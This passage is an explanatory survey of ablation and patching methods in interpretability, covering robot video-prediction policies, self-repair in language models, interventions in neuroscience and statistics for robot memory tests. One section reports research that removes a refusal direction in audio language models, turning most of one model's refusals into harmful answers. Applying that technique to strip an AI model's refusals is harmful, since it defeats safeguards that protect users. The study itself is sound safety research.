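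Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. The finished policy had been pretrained on data from many robots and the retrained ones had not, so each set has its own baseline. Subtracting 5 points from 92.55 therefore does not measure off-distribution damage.

A network that never reads video in layers 10–19 can learn these tasks almost as well as one that does, presumably by using the video in other layers or by relying more on the current image. The collapse to 0.25% therefore shows that this trained network depends on the connection, not that the tasks require it. The 10-point difference between baselines is far too small to explain the contrast between these results by itself, although pretraining may have made the policy rely more on the forecasts.

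A simple way to put both tests on one baseline is to mask the policy that scored 83%. Another is to retrain the policy without the connection, starting from the same pretrained weights. If the 83% policy also scored near zero when masked, pretraining would not be the explanation.

If the arm depends on a connection, it may use what the forecast shows, or it may only need some forecast to be there, as the arm in the cup example needs its 10. Masking also raises the attention shares of the remaining tokens, because the shares always add up to one. In layers 10–19, video receives an average of 24.3% of the movement tokens' attention, so masking it raises the remaining shares by about a third in ten consecutive layers. This never happened in training. If such a disturbance were enough to cause a collapse, other masks that remove more attention should do at least as much damage.

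| Masked from the movement tokens | Share of attention removed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 92.80% |
| Video, layers 0–9 | 14.1% | 91.98% |
| Instruction and current image from the vision-language model, layers 0–9 | 75.4% | 76.53% |
| Video, layers 10–19 | 24.3% | 0.25% |
| Video, layers 20–29 | 15.3% | 65.82% |

The mask in the third row removes three-quarters of the attention and roughly quadruples the remaining shares, yet the robot still succeeds three times out of four. This is evidence against the crudest explanation. Within layers 10–19, masking only the video model's tokens for the current image left success at 81.40%, while masking only the predicted frames reduced it to 3.55%. The policy is evidently sensitive to the absence of the predicted frames in particular. That doesn't show that the frames' content matters, and Wang and colleagues note that success could collapse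 merely because an expected input is missing.

### Forecasts from another episode

Wang and colleagues tested the content by leaving the connection open and changing what came through it. For each of five tasks, they recorded a successful episode (the donor) and saved the keys and values of its predicted frames in layers 10–19. They then ran five other episodes of the same task. In each, the first three times the policy chose a series of movements, they replaced the keys and values of its predicted frames in those layers with the donor's. The instruction, current image and robot state still came from the new episode.

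| Task | Own forecasts | Donor's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a bottle | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Place an empty cup | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Stack two blocks | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Click a bell | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| Grab a roller | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| Total | 25/25 | 4/25 |

This is stronger evidence than the mask because the arm received forecasts of the usual form, from a run that had gone well. No tokens were missing, so attention did not have to be redistributed among fewer of them. The best evidence is how the robot failed.

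In the bottle task, the robot should use its right arm if the bottle's opening faces left and its left arm if it faces right. The donor had used its right arm, and with the donor's forecasts the robot also began with its right arm in all five episodes. This was the wrong arm in three episodes, and the robot never recovered. In the other two, the arm was correct, but the robot's first grasp followed the donor's and missed the bottle. After the replacement stopped, the robot located the bottle again and succeeded on the second try.

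Damage from a strange input could make a robot fail, but we wouldn't expect it to make the robot imitate one particular episode. The two missed grasps are useful for the same reason, because those robots used the correct arm but went wrong in a way that matches the donor.

The arm-choice result rests on very few cases, though. Two of the five robots would have used the right arm anyway, so only three switched. All three switched to the right arm, because there was only one donor for the task. The result would look the same if this policy tends to fall back on its right arm whenever something disrupts it. A donor that had used its left arm would settle this. If the robot then picked up left-facing bottles with its left arm, a fallback to the right could not be the reason.

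Five episodes per task are also too few to estimate the success rate on any single task precisely. A policy with a true success rate of 45% would fail all five about one time in twenty, so even 0/5 is consistent with a wide range of true success rates. The total of 4/25 is much too low to be due to chance, but it reflects the effect of only five particular donors.

The more serious gap is the lack of a donor with the same content. Every replacement changed what the forecast showed and also transplanted keys and values from one episode into another. The transplant itself might lower the success rate, for example because the donor's features were computed alongside a slightly different image. Measuring this effect would require a donor episode in which the bottle has the same position and orientation, so that the forecast movement is nearly the same. Studies of robot memory make this comparison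 with same-fact and different-fact swaps. If same-content forecasts left success near 25/25, the drop to 4/25 would be due to the content. If they reduced it to, say, 15/25, about half of the drop would have another cause.

The missing control matters most for the tasks other than the bottle, because the published result for those tasks is only a count of failures. Combining a forecast of one cup's position with an image of another cup might disrupt the policy without steering it toward any particular location.

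### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Content substitution has its own false positives, and the best-known one arises when a researcher replaces only a single direction in the activity. The calculation resembles directional ablation. Instead of subtracting the activity along a direction r, one sets it to the value from a donor run:

x′ = x + (d·r − x·r)r,

where x is the current activity, d is the donor's activity and r has length 1. If the network then behaves as it did in the donor run, it is tempting to conclude that r is where the network keeps the relevant information.

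In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network with three hidden units where this conclusion fails. For an input z, the units hold (z, 0, z), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The output is 0 × z + 2 × 0 + 1 × z = z, which comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, like the i + j unit in the adding network described earlier. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

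Now run the network on 1 and patch in activity from a run on 5:

| What the patch replaces | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the correct one, although it combines two units that do nothing when patched separately. The donor and the current run differ by 4 in the first unit. Patching along the diagonal splits this difference equally between the units, adding 2 to each. Adding 2 to the first unit has no effect, but adding 2 to the second opens a pathway that is closed in every normal run, which raises the output by 4.

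Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when they looked for a direction that encodes whether Mary or John is named first in a sentence. Their search method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the answer as desired. They applied it to a block of 3,072 hidden units that feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the block's activity can't affect anything later in the network. The block therefore has many possible directions like the first unit's.

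Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, measured in log-odds. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. In the residual stream, the main channel to which every layer adds its results, the corresponding figures were 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%, so there the effect didn't depend on a disconnected part. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

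They call the first result an illusion, though they admit that it is hard to define the true explanation of a network. The block might contain two signals that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The model is unlikely to have learned a direction that exists regardless of its weights. They advise searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and not relying on the final output alone.

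### Is it an illusion?

Several members of the Stanford group that developed distributed alignment search responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the label "illusion" and call the phenomenon a fact about how networks represent information. They also object to the evidence, because the patch in GPT-2's block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A shift in log-odds can look large even when the answer doesn't change. For instance, if the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model's preference for it halves but its answer stays the same.

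Makelov and colleagues defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so three components with effects of this size could together change it. That defence is reasonable for a study of small contributions, but it also means that the result shows a small shift in the model's preferences, not control over its answers.

A second test, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, produced much larger effects. But the researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction found this way probably wouldn't work for any other fact.

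Their most interesting objection applies the test for illusions to the third unit of the three-unit network, which everyone agrees is the correct answer. Part of that unit's direction also has no effect on the output, because a change in the third unit can cancel a change in the second. When they remove this part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

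This depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removal shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. They mention that the original code rescales it to length 1 and expect this to make the failure worse, but it restores the output to 5. The misleading diagonal direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and also 5 with it. So in this network, the test can't distinguish the two directions with rescaling and ranks the wrong one higher without it. Because the network has a single output, whatever remains of any direction after the removal points the same way, which causes the problem. GPT-2's block has 768 outputs and doesn't have this problem, so the toy network illustrates the illusion well but is a poor place to judge the test.

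Grant and colleagues describe the case in a way that doesn't require deciding what counts as an illusion. A dormant direction by definition doesn't vary in normal operation, so any patch that moves the activity along it takes the network outside its normal states. All normal states of the small network have the form (z, 0, z). Neither (3, 2, 1) nor (1, 0, 5), the result of the correct patch, has this form, so leaving the normal states can't distinguish a bad patch from a good one.

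Whether the patched states (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1) are harmless depends on the claim the patch is meant to support. Both produce the same output as the normal state (5, 0, 5), so both are harmless if the claim is only about the output. If the claim is about which units carry the signal, (1, 0, 5) gives the right answer because it differs from the normal state only in a unit that nothing reads. The state (3, 2, 1) gives the wrong answer because it produces the output 5 through a unit that is inactive in every normal run.

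The swaps in EWAM are less prone to this problem than patching a direction. Wang and colleagues replaced the complete keys and values of the predicted frames, and they didn't search for a replacement that gave the effect they wanted. However, training never paired a donor's forecast with another episode's image. The copied arm choice is good evidence that predicted frames can steer this robot, but weaker evidence that they do so through the same mechanism when the forecast and the image agree.

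## When a used representation can be disabled without visible effect

A robot can use its video predictor and still succeed just as often when a researcher disables it, if another part of the network supplies the same information. Concluding that the robot doesn't use the predictor would then be a false negative. Running more attempts doesn't help, because disabling that module alone has no effect on success. The researcher has to disable the other source as well.

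### Two modules that can replace each other

Suppose a robot has a video predictor and a memory that stores the last few camera frames. In its first task, it has to catch a sliding cup. The predictor forecasts where the cup will be, but the arm can also work this out from how far the cup moved between stored frames, so either module is enough. In the second task, someone points at one of several cups and then knocks them all against a wall. The arm needs the memory to pick the right cup, and it needs the predictor because the stored frames don't reliably show where the cup will go after it bounces. The table gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

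| Predictor | Memory | First task: either is enough | Second task: it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | 1 | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who disabled one module at a time would conclude that both were useless in the first task. In the second, each module would seem responsible for the entire success, so the two effects would add up to 2 even though performance could drop by at most 1.

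A full two-by-two design runs all four rows. Write Y(P, M) for the success rate, with P = 1 if the arm can read the predictor and M = 1 if it can read the memory. The interaction is the damage from disabling both modules minus the damage from disabling each one alone:

interaction = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

= Y(0,1) + Y(1,0) − Y(1,1) − Y(0,0).

This is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1 in the first task, 0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 in the second, and 0 for modules whose contributions simply add up. Real success rates are less tidy. If a robot succeeds in 80% of attempts when intact, 78% without the predictor, 77% without the memory and 40% without either, the single effects are 2 and 3 points, the joint effect is 40 and the interaction is 35. (Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many attempts per condition, because it combines four rates instead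 of two.)

The size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, depends on the scale. Suppose success is 20% with neither module, 40% with either one and 80% with both. Disabling one module lowers success by 40 percentage points and disabling both lowers it by 60, so the interaction is 60 − (40 + 40) = −20, as if the modules needed each other. But each module doubles the success rate whether or not the other is there, so there is no interaction when effects are measured as ratios. The pattern in the first task, with no single effects and a large joint one, shows up on any scale.

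The two-by-two design does not show whether the robot in the first task uses its forecasts when both modules work. It may follow the forecast and use the stored frames only when there is no forecast, or it may rely on the frames even when it has a forecast. Giving the robot a forecast from another scene would distinguish these cases, because the robot would go to the wrong place only if it followed the forecast.

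### Why researchers rarely test every combination

Each additional module doubles the number of on-off combinations, so n modules have 2ⁿ of them.

| Design | Conditions | 4 modules | 10 modules | 27 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, and each module off alone | n + 1 | 5 | 11 | 28 |
| The same, and each pair off | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 11 | 56 | 379 |
| Every combination | 2ⁿ | 16 | 1,024 | 134,217,728 |

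Pairwise ablation finds any backup that consists of one other module. It would miss the backups in a robot with three sources for the cup's position, any one of which is enough, because the robot still performs normally with any two disabled.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHARP*, encountered the case in the last column of this table with an agent harness, the software that gives a language model its tools, instructions and procedures. They switched off each of the harness's 27 parts individually, then removed increasingly large groups of parts whose individual removal had not clearly lowered performance. On a benchmark of general questions, the success rate was 29.44% with the full harness, 35.00% without 24 of the parts, and 14.44% without all 27.

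Removing the 24 parts together is an efficient way to check many null results at once. If those parts had only been compensating for one another, the score should have dropped. Instead it rose, though the increase could easily be due to chance. The drop after the last three parts were removed is harder to interpret. Those three clearly mattered once the other 24 were gone, but some of the 24 might have compensated for them in the full harness. Removing only those three from the full harness would test this.

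Shapley averaging condenses all the combinations into one number per module. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a group among its members. One adds the modules in every possible order, records how much success rises when a given module joins, and takes the average. For two modules,

predictor's share = ½[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + ½[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)].

In the first task, the predictor's Shapley share is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, although ablating it alone showed no effect. The shares always add up to the total effect. But the second task also gives ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½, so a Shapley share can't distinguish a module with a backup from an indispensable one.

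Calculating each module's exact share requires testing every combination of modules. Adding modules in random orders gives an estimate and takes n − 1 new conditions per order, where n is the number of modules. For 27 modules, 100 orders take about 2,600 conditions and reduce the sampling error in each share to 5 points or less, if adding a module never lowers the success rate. This ignores noise in the success rates. Many of these conditions leave a trained network without most of its modules, which may be so unlike its training that the results mean little.

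### Repair within a single run

Language models contain backups that nobody designed. An attention layer has several heads, each doing its own matching and averaging. The heads and the other layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and the network uses the sum to score every possible next token.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top-scoring token. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output should also disturb whatever depends on it.

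For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the favoured token's score by less than that layer's direct contribution. In the examples studied closely, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed, and late layers that normally lower the favoured token's score lowered it less. At middle depths, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was how networks learn to compensate like this.

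McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to show how removing a component can have no effect. The network's output is y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x is a component that normally equals u. In one version, f = −x, so the second term always cancels the first. In the other, f is 0 when x equals u and supplies u otherwise, which is self-repair. The last column of this table extends their example to content substitution, for an input of 5.

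| | Intact, x = 5 | x set to 0 | x set to 3, from another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Setting x to 0 changes neither network's output, although x supplies the whole answer in one and nothing in the other. Replacing x with its value from another input distinguishes the two networks, because the one that uses x can make up for a missing value but does not remove a wrong one. Likewise, in the puzzle-solving network, replacing the fast state with one from another maze did far more damage than replacing it with zeros.

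Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some compensation, but it was partial and erratic. For a single head, it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's entire contribution on others, where removing the head raised the correct token's score.

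Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, which divides the activity by a measure of its size. Suppose the activity is (8, 6), which has length 10, and the score is the first number divided by the length, or 0.80. A head that supplies 2 of the 8 has a direct effect of 2/10, or 0.20. Without that head, the activity is (6, 6), the length is about 8.5 and the score is 0.71. The score falls by only 0.09, although no other component has changed its output. Some apparent repair is therefore a side effect of the ablation, and they recommend either not replacing the head's output with zeros or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

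### Backups and counterweights

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 Small, when it completes a sentence with the right name. Three heads copy the correct name into the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

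GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so there are about 10⁴³ combinations to ablate. Gong and colleagues avoid testing them all by removing the three known heads, measuring how much each of the other 141 matters without them, and subtracting how much it matters in the intact model. This takes 284 conditions. The change in a head's effect includes its interactions with every combination of the removed heads, so it also covers backups that pairwise tests would miss.

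Their score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. So the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads, not to damage in general. The method's main limitation is that it requires already knowing which part to remove.

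Gong and colleagues also removed the three heads while holding the suspected backups at their normal outputs. The model's preference for the correct name then dropped sharply, which confirms that the backups had been compensating for the missing heads. A robotics researcher could run the same test on a video predictor by recording the memory's output in the intact system, then replaying it on the same frames with the predictor disabled.

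Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair generally comes from opposition already at work in the intact model, rather than from a backup taking over. They call this opposition a counterweight, and ablation only lifts it. Rushing and Nanda had earlier described a mechanism of this kind, in which one component adds to a score and a later one subtracts, say, 70% of whatever the first adds. If the first adds 10, the score is 3. Removing the first lowers the score by 3 instead of 10, because the subtraction disappears too.

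They tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just removing the signal in these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much other components contributed to the correct verdict and fitted

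contribution = own + γλ.

A backup component, which switches on only when the signal disappears, would make a flat contribution as the signal weakens and then jump. A counterweight's contribution should change linearly with the signal's strength, with a negative slope γ. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. The contribution of one neuron in Google's Gemma model went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the core signal weakened and then reversed. An ordinary ablation would have made this neuron look like a backup.

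The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the figures don't show that most components are counterweights. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues, however, describe the backups in the same model as dormant. The two studies may be measuring different heads, or the same heads in different ways.

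A two-by-two design can distinguish a pure backup from a pure counterweight. In this invented example, the main component adds 10 to a score.

| Damage to the score from removing | Perfect backup | Counterweight subtracting 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Main component only | 0 | 3 |
| Second component only | 0 | −7 |
| Both | 10 | 3 |
| Interaction | 10 | 7 |

The interaction is large and positive in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two mechanisms. The middle row can, because removing a counterweight raises the score, while removing a dormant backup doesn't change it. The mechanism also affects what counts as a false negative. Single ablation misses a contribution of 10 when there is a backup, but with a counterweight, the damage of 3 accurately measures what the intact model would lose, even though the component's direct contribution is larger.

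*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that such opposition is part of normal operation. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly against the layer just before it. The next layer's opposition grew when the researchers doubled a layer's contribution and weakened roughly in proportion when they shrank it. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing layer's direction, especially early in the network. They caution that complete removal creates states that never occur in normal use, so this compensation may have a separate cause.

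### Repair by retraining

In all of these experiments, the weights stayed the same and the network compensated within a single pass. A retrained network can compensate differently, by learning a route that did not exist before, as EWAM presumably did when it was trained without predicted video in its middle layers.

Researchers can also add the compensation deliberately. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) describes a method that removes parts of a language model and then adds compensation to its attention heads. Good performance after such a repair is not evidence that the original model did not use the removed parts.

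### Refusals in audio models

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, compared single and joint removal in models that refuse harmful spoken requests. An audio language model attaches a speech front end to a text model already trained to refuse such requests. Foo and Lee used 588 pairs of spoken prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless prompt on the same subject. At each layer they tested, they found the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, removed it, and rescaled the remaining activity to its original length.

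They measured a refusal margin, the model's preference for starting its answer with a word like "Sorry" over a word like "Sure". They tested the directions on four categories of harm that they had not used to find those directions. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the model they studied most closely, the intact margin was 6.85.

| Where they removed the direction | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Output of the speech front end | −0.01 |
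| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Layers 8 to 15 together | −6.01 |

At layer 8, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was almost perfectly decodable, but removing it there had about one-seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together had 85% of the effect of removal at layer 16 in the same run, while removing random directions from those layers had almost no effect. One possible explanation is self-repair, in which later layers restore a direction that is missing from only one layer.

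Foo and Lee point out that the joint test can't establish this, because layer 15 has a large effect alone. Removing the direction from the residual stream at layer 15 also removes whatever earlier layers had written along it, so layer 15 alone might account for most of the −6.01. A better test would cover only layers 8 to 13, since the single-layer effects start to rise at layer 14. If removing the direction at any one of those six layers had little effect, but removing it at all six had a large effect, compensation by the layers in between would be a much stronger explanation.

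The study's rescue step addresses a different doubt, whether the damage at layer 16 came from losing the direction or from disturbing the network in some other way. For each prompt, Foo and Lee recorded how far the activity extended along the direction, removed the direction, and then put the recorded amount back. They calculated

recovery = (margin after rescue − margin after removal) / (intact margin − margin after removal).

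Removal lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, and the rescue recovered 95% of the loss. Restoring an amount along a random direction recovered none of it. The damage therefore came almost entirely from one missing number per prompt. Foo and Lee did not apply the rescue to the joint removal, so the rescue provides no evidence about self-repair.

The front-end result is probably another kind of false negative. Removing one direction from the front end's output lowered the margin by only 0.01, and removing 16 directions lowered it by 0.14. But in a small test on 16 recordings, zeroing the audio encoder's whole output lowered it by 4.7. The audio information probably reaches the text model through many directions, or in a form this method can't capture, which would explain why removing a few directions has little effect.

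A model's answers may stay the same even when the margin changes a lot. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of DeSTA2.5's, although the margin fell by a similar amount in both models (7.10 and 6.03). DeSTA2.5 started from a higher margin of 8.18, so the remaining margin may have been enough to keep it refusing. This explanation is tentative because the baseline margins and the reductions come from separate runs. Part of the effect in Qwen2.5-Omni may also reflect wording, because the harmless prompts came from templates. With more natural harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79 but was still far larger than at layer 8.

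### Silencing parts of the brain

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem in animals. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, trained monkeys to report which way a pattern was moving by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity builds up as a decision forms. An observer could predict the monkey's choice from fluctuations in a single neuron's activity with an average accuracy of 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT, where 0.5 is chance.

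The researchers then injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. The monkeys seemed able to do the task without LIP, even though it was the area from which an observer could best read their decision. The LIP injections clearly worked, because the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often in a separate task that let them choose freely between two targets.

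Katz and colleagues checked whether the brain was compensating for the silenced LIP. Performance did not drift within or across sessions in a way that suggested compensation. They also placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, so that the other hemisphere could contribute less, and this made no clear difference. But they acknowledged that other areas might process the same information in parallel, as the two modules do in the first robot task.

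Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue in LIP and followed four monkeys trial by trial. In the first 100 trials, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. In most sessions this bias had faded almost completely by trial 500, although recordings showed that the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys given the drug by injection, the initial bias also weakened from session to session.

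Averaging over a whole session can almost hide such an effect. If a bias starts at 20 percentage points and falls steadily to zero over 500 trials, it averages only 3.3 points over a 1,500-trial session. Averaging can't fully explain the earlier null result, since Katz and colleagues had checked for changes within sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left many relevant neurons active, which would have weakened the effect and sped up compensation. The motion displays also differed, and the earlier one may have given the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time.

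A robot policy with fixed weights can't adapt like this over hundreds of separate attempts unless it carries a memory from one attempt to the next, but it can compensate within an attempt. If an arm misses the cup because its forecast is disabled, it may see the cup again and succeed on a second reach. The first movement can therefore show a dependence on the forecast that doesn't appear in the success rate.

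*The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports a closer biological parallel to the two-by-two design. In mice, silencing either of two motor areas alone affected behaviour less than silencing both, and during a delay before the response, the animals could still discriminate with either one silenced. The paper mentions redundancy and compensation by other areas as possible reasons. The delay-period result is the stronger evidence for these, because the single effects were absent. The larger joint effect is not enough by itself, because two independent contributions would also have a larger effect together than either has alone.

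Sudden silencing can also make a brain area seem necessary for a skill that animals can perform without it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing part of the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill, but rats with permanent damage to the same area performed normally when the researchers tested them 5 to 10 days later. One rat that went through both procedures showed the same contrast. Zebra finches sang badly when the researchers silenced a small area called Nif, but when the researchers permanently destroyed it, the birds' songs were normal by the time they started singing again two days later.

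Recordings in the finches suggest why. Nif sends input to another area, HVC, which times the song. When the researchers destroyed Nif, HVC's activity collapsed, then recovered over the following hours and days. HVC apparently needed some input from Nif to stay excitable but didn't need Nif to supply the song, much as a robot arm might need a forecast to be present, whatever its content. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* likewise found that silencing one group of neurons produced mixed responses in the surrounding network.

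Recovery after silencing can therefore mean that other areas took over the silenced area's function, or that the area never had that function and silencing it temporarily disrupted neighbouring areas. Otchy and colleagues favour the second explanation for their animals because the rats could not practise before the test, and both the rats' movements and the birds' songs returned in their original, individual form. The monkeys in the LIP study kept practising throughout and were rewarded for each correct answer, so they could have learned another way to decide.

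## Robot memory: switching it off and changing what it says

A robot's memory is easier to test than a monkey's brain because researchers can read the stored records and swap them. Suppose a robot sees a cup go into the left drawer and has to fetch it later, when all the drawers are closed. A researcher can block the memory and see whether the robot does worse. The researcher can also replace the record with one from another day, when the cup went into the right drawer, and see whether the robot opens that drawer. But the other day's record also differs in lighting, camera noise and arm position, and any of these could affect the robot's behavior.

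### Seven conditions

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, add controls for this problem. In their Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol, a robot repeats the same task from the same starting state under up to seven conditions:

| Condition | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Memory on | Leaves the memory as it is |
| Reads blocked | Stops the robot from reading the memory, or empties it |
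| Correct answer supplied | Gives the robot the right fact or decision directly |
| Exact repeat | Runs the first condition again |
| Smallest change | Moves every stored number by the least possible amount |
| Same-fact swap | Inserts a record from another episode with the same relevant fact |
| Different-fact swap | Inserts a record from another episode with a different relevant fact |

In the loaded-but-disabled control, the memory stays loaded but the robot's reads are blocked, which measures the effect of reading it. Supplying the correct answer gives an upper limit on what memory could achieve, because the robot can then fail only in its movements. Repeating the run exactly measures how often outcomes change without any intervention.

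The smallest change moves each number by one unit in the last place (ULP), to the next value the computer's number format can represent. For a number just above 1, that is about 0.0000001 in a common 32-bit format and 0.001 in a 16-bit one. This change leaves every fact in the record intact, so it tests how sensitive the robot is to tiny disturbances.

Both swaps insert a record from another episode, and they differ mainly in whether the relevant fact changes. (The experiment that gave EWAM another episode's forecasts had no same-fact swap.)

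Each attempt with normal memory forms a pair with an attempt at the same scene under another condition. In n pairs, let b be the number that go from success to failure and c the number that go from failure to success. Luo and colleagues then calculate

net benefit: D = (b − c)/n

outcome changes: ρ = (b + c)/n

fact specificity: θ = ρ(different-fact swap) − ρ(same-fact swap).

If 10 of 100 pairs change from success to failure and another 10 change from failure to success, D is 0 because the success rate stays the same, but ρ is 20% because 20 outcomes changed.

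### Nineteen successes lost, twelve gained

In the simulated task Remember Color 3, a coloured cube appears and then disappears, and the robot has to choose the cube of that colour from a set of three. It attempts each scene twice, and during the second attempt it can read records from the first. Before the second attempt, Luo and colleagues replaced these records with ones from an episode with a different colour.

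Across 193 pairs, the swap changed 16.06% of outcomes, and the robot's success rate was 3.63 percentage points higher with its own records. These two figures are enough to recover the counts:

b + c = 0.1606 × 193 = 31

b − c = 0.0363 × 193 = 7

so b = 19 and c = 12. The swap turned 19 successes into failures and 12 failures into successes, and the other 162 pairs came out the same way twice.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired outcomes like these, uses only the 31 pairs that changed. If the swap had no overall tendency to help or harm, each of these pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 12 would happen about 28% of the time. The net loss could therefore easily be due to chance.

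Pairing makes the comparison more precise because some scenes are easy or hard under both conditions. The standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points here. With two separate groups of 193 attempts and success rates of about a third, it would be about 4.8.

The swap affected individual attempts, changing 31 outcomes while the exact repeat changed none. But with a p-value of 0.28, the data do not establish a net loss.

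### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The 95% confidence interval for the net loss runs from about −2 to +9 points, so the data are compatible with no loss and with quite a large one. The interval was even wider in another experiment, which used three tasks from the SimplerEnv-Bridge benchmark. Blocking the memory turned 13 successes into failures and 6 failures into successes in 72 pairs. The robot did 9.7 points better with its memory, with an interval from −7 to +26 points. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), but this does not show that memory had no effect, since the benefit could be as large as 26 points.

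A statistically significant difference can be small. In a shell game, where the robot has to touch the right one of three cups, Luo and colleagues blacked out the camera once the cups had closed. The robot succeeded in 73.5% of attempts with its memory and 69.5% without. In nine pairs of attempts it succeeded only with memory, and in one pair only without it (p = 0.02). The upper bound on the benefit was 7.7 percentage points, below the minimum of 10 that the researchers had decided beforehand to look for.

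To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, and concludes that the effect is smaller than this only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

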